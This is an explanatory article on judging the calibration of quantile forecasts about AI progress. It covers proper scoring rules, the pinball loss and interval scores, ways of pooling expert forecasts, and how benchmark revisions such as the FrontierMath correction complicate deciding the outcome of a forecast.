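# Scoring the Calibration of Quantile Forecasts About Future AI Capabilities

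## What a quantile forecast says and what calibration means

A quantile forecast gives several possible values for an uncertain future number, each with the probability that the number will turn out no higher than that value. Forecasts of AI progress often take this form. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Other forecasters have given quantiles for benchmark scores, the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of AI companies.

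A single-number prediction can be scored by subtracting it from the outcome. A quantile forecast also expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, and no single outcome can confirm or refute a statement like "75% likely". Meteorologists developed much of the method for dealing with this problem, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery note in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), and the same method works for forecasts about AI.

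### Forecasters A and B

In January, two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, each forecast the best score any AI model will have reached by December on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a score from 0 to 100.

| Probability that the score is at or below the value | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 80 |
| Forecaster B | 50 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 |

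Every entry is a quantile. A's 75% quantile, or 75th percentile, is 65, so A gives a 75% chance that the score will be 65 or lower. The 50% quantile is the median, and A thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below it. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. A's 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile, 30, to the 95th, 80, with a 5% chance that the score falls below this range and a 5% chance that it falls above it. B's 90% interval runs from 50 to 60.

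Now put the scores along a horizontal axis and the probabilities up a vertical one, mark the five points, and join them with a rising curve. That curve is the cumulative distribution function, $F(x) = P(Y \le x)$: for any score $x$ it gives the probability that the outcome $Y$ ends at or below $x$. A's curve is a long gentle slope that passes 0.05 at 30 and reaches 0.95 only at 80. B's is a cliff, close to zero until about 50 and almost at the top by 60. In a picture of where the probability sits, A's forecast would be a low, broad hill around 55 and B's a thin spike around 56. (Five quantiles do not settle the whole curve. B's numbers leave open whether the last 5% of probability lies just above 60 or stretches all the way to 100.)

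The outcome in December is 70. B's median missed by 14 points and A's by 15, so B had the slightly better single guess. But 70 is well inside A's 90% interval, at roughly the 82nd percentile when interpolating linearly between A's quantiles, while B gave only a 5% chance to outcomes above 60. B looks overconfident, though one question cannot establish it, because a forecaster whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still miss one time in ten.

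### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, and the outcome falls below the 25th percentile on a quarter of the questions. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast is. Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so sharpness can be measured before the outcomes are known. In January, B was already the sharper forecaster, with an interval 10 points wide against A's 50.

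Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. An interval from 0 to 100 always contains a benchmark score, so it tells the reader nothing. Labeled as a 90% interval, it is also miscalibrated, because it contains the outcome every time. But a forecaster could fix the calibration by giving 0 to 100 on nine questions out of ten and, on the tenth, a narrow interval that the outcome is certain to miss. The intervals would then contain the outcome exactly 90% of the time and still be useless.

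Sharpness alone is worse, because a forecaster can maximize it by naming a single value with certainty. Wide intervals can also contain too few of the outcomes. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from the news and let them search older articles first. Every model's intervals contained fewer than 90% of the outcomes, ranging from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but contained only 68.0%, so much of that width was evidently in the wrong places.

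Gneiting and colleagues combined the two properties in a principle that most of the field has since adopted: a forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They argued for it with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds a computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which one can think of as today's state of the weather. It then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on μ, also with variance 1. Four artificial forecasters competed:

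- The ideal forecaster knew μ and stated exactly the distribution that the outcome came from.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run spread of outcomes, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knew μ but blurred the right distribution with a copy of it one unit too high or too low.
- Hamill's forecaster, a construction that goes back to a 2001 paper by Hamill, passed each job at random to one of three students, of whom one always aimed too high, one too low and one too wide.

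| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

How often the intervals contain the outcome gives no reason to prefer any of the four forecasters, but the widths of their intervals differ. In AI forecasting, the equivalent of the climatological forecaster is someone who answers every question about next year's benchmark gain with the spread of past yearly gains. That person may be perfectly calibrated as long as the future resembles the past, but still knows less than someone who has looked at this year's models.

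The principle began as a loosely worded conjecture. Gneiting and colleagues built examples in which a forecaster passes a weak calibration test and yet is sharper than the ideal forecaster, which a meaningful test should rule out. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) addressed this with a stricter requirement called autocalibration, which means that across all the occasions when a forecaster states a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest also has the lowest expected loss. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that not everyone thinks sharpness needs separate attention, but it is hard to see how one could rank forecasters without considering it.

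### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. The obvious rule for intervals is a bad one:

If a scoring rule gives one point when the outcome lands inside the interval and no points otherwise, a forecaster's best strategy is always to state 0 to 100, whatever they believe.

The rule is improper, which means that a forecaster can expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe. Some improper rules distort forecasts in the opposite direction. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) describes an early attempt that added the forecast's variance, as a penalty, to the squared error of its mean. This rule penalizes both error and vagueness, but the stated variance affects only the penalty, so the best strategy is to state one's true mean and a variance of zero.

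A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Write $S(F, y)$ for the score of forecast $F$ when the outcome is $y$, with lower scores better. The rule is proper if, for every pair of distributions $F$ and $G$,

$$\mathsf{E}_{Y \sim G}[S(G, Y)] \le \mathsf{E}_{Y \sim G}[S(F, Y)].$$

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes $G$ gets the best expected score by stating $G$. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory and stress that such rules give forecasters a reason to think carefully and be honest. The guarantee holds only on average, so a forecaster who misstates their beliefs can still get lucky on any one question.

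For intervals, the standard proper rule adds the width of the interval to a penalty for any outcome outside it, and the penalty grows with the distance of the miss. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on an artificial time series with changing volatility, making 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for producing 95% intervals. One used the true distribution at each step, another used the same long-run interval throughout, and the third used the intervals that were narrowest on average while still containing 95% of outcomes. All three contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time, with average widths of 4.00 for the true distribution, 5.45 for the fixed interval and 3.79 for the third method. Anyone who read "sharpness subject to calibration" as "take the narrowest intervals with the right hit rate" would have picked the third method, but its average score was 10.64, worse than the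 true distribution's 9.55 (the fixed interval scored 16.09). Its intervals were narrower on average because they shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile.

So a score can reveal faults that a hit rate and an average width both miss, but it does not replace a calibration check. A calibration check tests whether a reader can take a single forecaster's probabilities at face value, and it has a fixed standard, since 90% intervals should contain 90% of outcomes. Scores are for comparing forecasters on the same questions, so a score of 9.55 means nothing without another to compare it with. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across different sets of questions, where the difficulty of the questions gets mixed up with the forecaster's skill.

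Coverage and score can rank forecasters differently. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, GPT-5.4's intervals contained slightly more outcomes than GPT-5.1's, 75.3% against 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 had the clearly better score. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, split the expected interval score into the inherent uncertainty of the outcomes, minus a term for how much the forecasts distinguish one case from another, plus a term for miscalibration. A poor total alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster faced hard questions, knew little, or was overconfident.

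### The quantities that AI forecasts concern

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, and equal gains in score are not equally difficult. A rise from 50% to 52% removes one error in 25, while a rise from 96% to 98% removes half of the errors.

Compute, revenue and the length of task a model can complete all grow by multiples, so errors in raw units are lopsided and the largest numbers dominate any average. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* describes how the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters to predict the record computing bill for a single AI experiment as of three dates: the ends of 2024, 2030 and 2050. If errors are measured in dollars, an ordinary miss on the 2050 figure could outweigh a forecaster's accuracy on the 2024 figure.

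Task length has become the most popular quantity of this kind. The research group METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of software tasks, then fits a curve for an AI model's probability of success as a function of that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Early in 2026, when the longest 50% horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest at the end of the year. An outcome of 12 hours would make that median wrong by 12 hours, and an outcome of 48 would make it wrong by 24, but both errors are one doubling.

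Counting in doublings helps but does not make each doubling equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The measure can also change a lot while a survey is open. On April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, starting from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

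Arrival dates are hard to score because the event may not have happened by the time of scoring, and may never happen. The second possibility is easy to overlook in the same survey's AGI forecast. Its median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, someone scoring the forecast then would know only that the date is later than 2040, and would have no outcome to put into a scoring rule.

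## Preparing the forecasts and fixing the outcome

Benchmark questions tend to have the opposite problem from arrival dates. When the deadline passes, two or three numbers could each serve as the outcome, and the gap between them can be as large as the forecasters' errors.

### Which result counts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, also ran questions about MATH. The best MATH score that counted at the end of June 2023 was 69.6%, from a model without a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run programs while it works. That August, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a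 code interpreter.

One reader argued that nothing in Metaculus's question text excluded the higher figure. One of MATH's makers answered that in early 2022 a comment under a Metaculus question had ruled out calculators. The restriction made sense because a contestant with a computer can solve many of these problems by trying a thousand answers, and the human scores on MATH came from people without calculators. But the same person conceded that another Metaculus question on MATH might lack the restriction, so two questions about the same benchmark could resolve almost 15 points apart.

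The deadline matters as much as the rules. Hypermind's forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% on June 30, 2022. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% that day. If Google had published a day later, the best known score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been a little too high instead of far too low. When a jump happens this close to a deadline, a scorer should report scores for the dates just before and just after the jump.

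Sometimes nobody runs the test that the question specifies. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that respondents had to predict the best score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", a set of open-ended machine learning problems from METR. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results and gave the outcome as 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks.

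Dropping two tasks changes the scale. The survey materials listed an estimated ceiling for each of the seven tasks, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 and averaging 1.82. The average would be 1.54 without the two highest and 2.03 without the two lowest. The outcome of 1.13 is also only the best measured score, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if anyone had tested them. A missing task made little difference on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Cotra, who took part in the survey, notes that the winning score of 82% came from Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of 39 tasks, with one of the benchmark's 40 tasks missing. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task.

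An outcome can also change after scoring has begun. OSWorld tests whether a model can carry out everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first reported a best 2025 score of 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. An 80% interval from 40% to 70% contains the first figure but not the second. The new score also put AI above the human score of 72.4% that respondents had seen in the survey.

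OSWorld changed during the year. Epoch AI found that a July 2025 update affected most task instructions, that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since then, and that another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live internet data. XLANG, which maintains the benchmark, fixed more than 300 issues in a revision called OSWorld-Verified. A forecast of "the best OSWorld score" could therefore refer to several versions of the benchmark.

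Organizations redefine their own measures too. In April 2025 OpenAI reorganized the framework it uses to rate the dangers of its models. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they could no longer settle a survey question on whether OpenAI would rate a model "High" for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Epoch AI's later table of results lists the answer as yes. Either decision is defensible, but the record will differ depending on whether it includes the question.

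A scorer also has to compare the published summary of a forecast with what the forecasters answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid progress" best described the state of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of a rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute changed the wording in the report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The outcome to score against is the panel's vote in 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% will vote "rapid" and an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will could both have answered 23%.

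Some question writers now settle most of this in advance. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market copied from a question in the AI Digest's 2026 survey, has unusually thorough rules. A system may use tools, but its computing may not cost more than paying people to do the same work, and it may not submit several answers and keep the best. The resolver may count the score of a 2026 model tested after the year ends. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, has the final say.

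### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Epoch AI had estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. On May 11, 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, it recorded the corrected version on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

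| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), model rankings stayed similar but all scores rose. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, so the errors had lowered the highest achievable score. If a perfect model had failed every problem with an error, it would have scored about 58% on the old version. The real maximum was probably higher, because models could still pass some of these problems, and on one public problem several models had found the right answer to the misstated question. Even so, someone who in 2025 forecast the best FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 was extrapolating from scores that the errors had lowered, and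 the correction then raised the scores for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

For example, suppose the outcome of 70 came from a corrected benchmark, and the old version would have shown 58. Forecaster B's 90% interval missed 70, but B would look excellent on the old version, because 58 is only two points from B's median and inside B's very narrow interval.

One could argue for the corrected version on the ground that forecasters meant "the share of these problems that AI can solve", which the new scores measure better. But the forecasters had old scores in front of them as reference points, and most of them probably reasoned from those. The following rules treat a forecast as a prediction of what the old test would have shown, unless the question's author decided otherwise:

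- For deadlines before June 12, 2026, keep the old outcome. The AI Digest's 2025 question stays at 40.7%, even though the number understates what the models could do.
- For later deadlines, apply any rule in the question text. Rules differ, so the same correction can have different effects. The Manifold market described above switches to an updated Tier 4 "with comparable difficulty", while another market on Manifold accepts only the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds problems or tiers.
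- Where the text has no rule, translate the new outcome into an old score with the help of models that have scores on both versions. If models with old scores of 30% and 40% reached 45% and 60% on the new version (invented numbers), then a new score of 52.5% corresponds to about 35%. This works only between models that have both scores. A record-breaking model with no old score would need an extrapolation, and the old ceiling makes that a guess.
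- Score the forecasts against both the raw and the translated outcome. If the two outcomes put the forecasters in a different order, leave the question out of the comparison for everyone. Metaculus took the blunter course with its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* before September 2026, where it annulled the Tier 4 part and settled the other three benchmarks.
- Keep forecasts from after May 11 separate, because their authors could have known that a revision was coming.
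- Take any baseline from the same version as the outcome. A "no change" baseline from the old version would count the correction as progress.

Smaller changes should also be recorded. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page shows that in November 2025, seven weeks before the AI Digest's deadline, it gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) per problem. In January 2026 it adjusted scores after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems. Each of the 48 private problems is worth about two percentage points.

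### What the forecaster knew

A forecast needs a date because the same numbers can go from insightful to outdated within a month. The AI Digest survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. During that period OpenAI announced o3, which raised the reference score for FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached by the end of 2024. Cotra answered on December 13, about a week before the announcement. Differences among pooled forecasts from before and after the announcement would mostly reflect when each respondent answered.

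Reference scores need checking. The 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3, possibly on a smaller set of problems than Epoch AI uses. The outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 reached at most 18.7%, so progress since o3 was closer to 22 points than to 17. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Epoch AI lists o3's 71.7% as the later reference score, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Some respondents were still reasoning from 55%. On Cybench, respondents saw 35% as the best score. The organizers had not noticed that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, another OpenAI model.

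Some forecasters also know more than the public does. One person who took part in Hypermind's contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament skipped the questions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, because they had known GPT-4's result many months before its release. Others with such knowledge may have forecast anyway. Some platforms keep old forecasts in the crowd's average until someone updates them, so the average can include forecasts based on outdated information. On those platforms, a scorer needs the date of each person's last edit as well as the date on which the average closed.

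### Checking the quantiles

Quantile values must not decrease from the 5th percentile to the 95th. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 study of 1,147 people recruited online, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues found that some respondents entered their five numbers in reverse order. Others entered numbers that rose to a peak at the median and fell again, perhaps because they were drawing a bell curve instead of giving values.

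A scorer can reasonably turn a fully reversed forecast around, provided they report it. Sorting the numbers of a bell-shaped forecast is a mistake, because it produces a forecast that nobody made. For example, 30, 45, 55, 45, 30 would become 30, 30, 45, 45, 55. It is safer to drop such forecasts and report how many were dropped. These errors are not a reason to avoid quantile questions. In the same study, people's accuracy on quantile questions in the first survey correlated at 0.58 with their accuracy in the last, compared with 0.26 when they instead gave probabilities for ranges of values.

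The next step is to check the forecasts against the benchmark's bounds. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey gave RE-Bench scores above the average ceiling of 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the ceiling. Intervals were also optional in that survey, and only 149 of the 380 people who answered the RE-Bench question gave a valid one, so any calibration figure from the survey describes a minority who volunteered.

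Finally, the interface may have shaped the forecast. On some questions Hypermind capped the standard deviation, so forecasters could not enter a distribution as wide as they wanted. One forecaster, Lifland, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that without the cap his 90% interval would have contained the result. On MATH he had not reached the cap, but he would have given more weight to high scores if the site had let him combine several distributions, as Metaculus does. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that the actual score, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile.

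Evidence from outside Hypermind also suggests that the cap cannot explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast in a tool with no such limit. Even for 2026, four years after the result came out, its forecast put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile. A scorer should still flag forecasts at a cap. They remain a fair test of what the platform published, but they are weaker evidence of what the forecaster believed.

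### From many forecasters to one forecast

Survey reports often show the median forecast with a band that covers, say, the middle half of the respondents' medians. The band measures only disagreement among respondents, though it looks like a prediction interval. If a hundred experts all gave a median of 50 and a 90% interval from 10 to 90, the band would have no width, even though every one of them was very uncertain. Murphy and colleagues attach a warning to their charts that such bands are not confidence intervals.

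They separate the two kinds of spread by building a pooled distribution, which gives every expert's forecast equal weight. If expert $i$'s distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the pool is

$$\text{average of the } \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{variance of the } \mu_i.$$

The first term is the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the second is the disagreement between people. Across all LEAP questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, the first made up 49% of the total and the second 51%, but the split varies. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, uncertainty within forecasts fell from 65% of the variation for 2025 to 53% for 2030. All these figures depend on the curve fitted to each expert's few quantiles, especially its assumed tails.

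If half of the variance is disagreement, the standard deviation of the experts' central forecasts is only about 0.7 times that of the pool, so reading the band of central forecasts as a prediction interval understates the group's uncertainty by roughly 30%. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

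Two common ways to combine forecasts are to average their quantiles and to average their probabilities. A's 5th percentile is 30 and B's is 50, so averaging the quantiles gives a combined 5th percentile of 40. Murphy and colleagues build their pool by averaging probabilities. With linear interpolation, A gives a 40% chance that the score will be 51 or lower, and B gives 10%. The average is 25%, so 51 is the combined 25th percentile. For the outermost values, this example assumes that B's remaining probability lies just outside the range from 50 to 60.

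| Probability that the score is at or below the value | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the quantiles | 40 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 61.5 | 70 |
| Average of the probabilities | 34 | 51 | 56 | 59 | 76 |

Averaging probabilities gives a 90% interval of 42 points rather than 30, but a narrower 50% interval, because B's narrow distribution supplies much of the probability near the center while A's wide one supplies the tails. The outcome of 70 lies exactly at the 95th percentile of the first combination and at about the 91st of the second.

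The difference is starker when forecasters disagree about where the outcome will be. Suppose one forecaster's 90% interval runs from 10 to 20 and another's runs from 80 to 90. Averaging their quantiles gives 45 to 55, a range both consider very unlikely, while averaging their probabilities keeps two separate peaks. Averaging probabilities has a drawback, though. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that pooling well-calibrated forecasts this way produces miscalibrated ones. The pooled forecast tends to be too wide, since each calibrated forecaster has already allowed for their own errors and the disagreement between them adds more width. When the individual forecasters are overconfident, the extra width can help.

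Neither method is right for every group, so a scorer should choose one before seeing the outcomes and report the choice with the score. The two methods can give the same panel different records. To find out whether individual members were calibrated, the scorer has to score each person's quantiles separately.

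## Scoring stated quantiles with pinball loss and interval scores

After fixing the outcome and checking the quantiles, a scorer can score each quantile separately. The standard choice is the pinball loss, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) traces to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett. The loss is also called the check function because its graph is a lopsided V, like a check mark.

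### The pinball loss

Let $q$ be the value a forecaster states for the quantile at level $\tau$ (0.95 for the 95th percentile), and let $y$ be the outcome. The pinball loss is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

Lower pinball loss is better, and the loss is zero only when the outcome equals the stated value. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error. At the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 per point when the stated value is below the outcome and 0.05 per point when it is above, so an underestimate adds nineteen times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size.

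This gives forecasters a reason to state a high value for the 95th percentile, but only up to the right height. Suppose a forecaster raises $q$ by a tiny amount. With probability $F(q)$ the outcome lies below $q$, and the increase costs $1-\tau$ per point. With probability $1-F(q)$ the outcome lies above, and the increase saves $\tau$ per point. The expected loss changes at the rate

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau.$$

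As long as $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ the rate is negative, so a higher value lowers the expected loss. Once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$ the rate is positive, so a lower value does. The minimum is where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. (If the forecaster gives no probability to some stretch of values at that height, every value in the stretch does equally well.)

Suppose a forecaster states 80 as the 95th percentile but believes there is a 90% chance that the score will be 80 or lower. Moving to 81 raises the pinball loss by 0.05 if the score is 80 or lower and reduces it by about 0.95 otherwise, so the expected loss falls by about 0.05. Raising the stated value keeps reducing the expected loss until the forecaster sees only a 5% chance of a higher score.

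The level also has a practical meaning, which *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives from the problem of stocking a medical resource. Suppose each unit costs $C$ and each unit of unmet need causes a loss of $L$. Overstocking wastes $C$ per spare unit, and understocking loses $L - C$ per missing unit. Dividing both by $L$ gives the pinball loss at level $\tau = 1 - C/L$. The 95th percentile is therefore the right amount to stock when a unit of unmet need causes a loss twenty times the cost of a unit. The same reasoning applies to anyone preparing for AI capabilities who would regret too little preparation much more than too much.

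### A and B on the pinball loss

Forecasters A and B each stated five quantiles for a benchmark score that turned out to be 70.

| Level | A's value | A's loss | B's value | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 | 50 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| 25% | 45 | 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 | 54 | 0.25 × 16 = 4.0 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 56 | 0.5 × 14 = 7.0 |
| 75% | 65 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 | 58 | 0.75 × 12 = 9.0 |
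| 95% | 80 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 60 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Mean | | 4.0 | | 6.1 |

B did better on the three lower quantiles, including the median, but scored worse overall. Both 95th percentiles were 10 points from the outcome, but A's was too high, for a pinball loss of 0.5, and B's was too low, for a loss of 9.5.

If the score had been 56, B would have won, with a mean loss of 0.3 to A's 1.6. B beats A for every outcome between 49.25 and 62.25, a range slightly wider than B's 90% interval. A's five values are almost exactly those of a normal distribution with mean 55 and standard deviation 15. If outcomes followed that distribution, B would beat A on about one question in three, but B's average loss would be about 36% higher than A's.

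### The interval score

The standard proper rule for intervals, width plus a penalty for a miss, is the interval score. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% interval, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. At 90%, each point by which the outcome misses the interval costs 20. A's interval runs from 30 to 80 and contains 70, so A's score is the width, 50. B's is 10 points wide and misses by 10, so B gets 10 + 20 × 10 = 210.

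With a factor of 20, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the width, and it lowers the penalty by 20 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the interval is 5%, which is what a central 90% interval should leave there.

The score is a rescaled sum of two pinball losses, one for each end. When the outcome is inside, the lower end costs $\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)$ and the upper end $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-y)$, which add up to $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)$. When the outcome is above the interval, the sum is

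$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l) + \Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)(y-u) = \frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l) + (y-u).$$

Multiplying either sum by $2/\alpha$ gives the interval score, and the same holds when the outcome falls below the interval. A's losses at the 5th and 95th percentiles were 2.0 and 0.5, so its interval score is 20 × (2.0 + 0.5) = 50. B's is 20 × (1.0 + 9.5) = 210.

In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) showed that essentially every score that makes the true central interval the best answer is a sum of two quantile losses, possibly on a transformed scale such as logarithms. If the score must also stay the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount, and must penalize misses above and below equally, the only options are the interval score and rescaled versions of it.

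The interval must be central because no proper score exists for an interval that is only required to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Many intervals meet that requirement, and a proper score would have to make all of them, and no others, best answers. Suppose an interval I has exactly a 90% chance under two distributions F and G. Then I is a best answer under both, and also under an even mixture of them, because the expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under F and G. Any interval that ties with I under the mixture must therefore be a best answer under both F and G. But an interval J with a 95% chance under F and an 85% chance under G has a 90% chance under the mixture. A proper score would have to tie J with I under the mixture while making J worse than I under both F and G, which is impossible. Brehmer and Gneiting found that the shortest 90%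 interval has no proper score either, at least for the kinds of distribution that arise in practice.

Reading a 90% interval as a central interval can cause trouble near a benchmark's ceiling. If a forecaster is "90% sure" of a score between 80 and 100, on a benchmark that ends at 100, the remaining 10% is all below 80, so 80 is their 10th percentile. A scorer who treats it as the 5th percentile of a central interval applies a penalty of 20 per point, when a penalty of 10 would make 80 the honest answer. Scoring 80 with the pinball loss at the 10% level avoids the problem. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, a post on the forum LessWrong that recommends the interval score for calibration training, points out that the score encourages forecasters to split the leftover 10% evenly between the two sides. Question writers who want an even split should ask for it in the question.

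### The weighted interval score

When a forecaster states several intervals and a median, the weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many research teams. For a median $m$ and $K$ central intervals,

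$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ that relates an interval score to its two pinball losses. Every stated quantile therefore counts equally, and the WIS is exactly twice the mean pinball loss. (With many evenly spaced levels it approaches the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, which scores a whole distribution.)

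A and B each have $K = 2$, with a 50% interval and a 90% interval. A's 50% interval, 45 to 65, is 20 wide and misses by 5, at a cost of 4 per point, so its score is 40. B's, 54 to 58, gets 4 + 4 × 12 = 52. Then

$$\mathrm{WIS}_A = \frac{7.5 + 0.05 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 40}{2.5} = 8.0, \qquad \mathrm{WIS}_B = \frac{7.0 + 0.05 \times 210 + 0.25 \times 52}{2.5} = 12.2.$$

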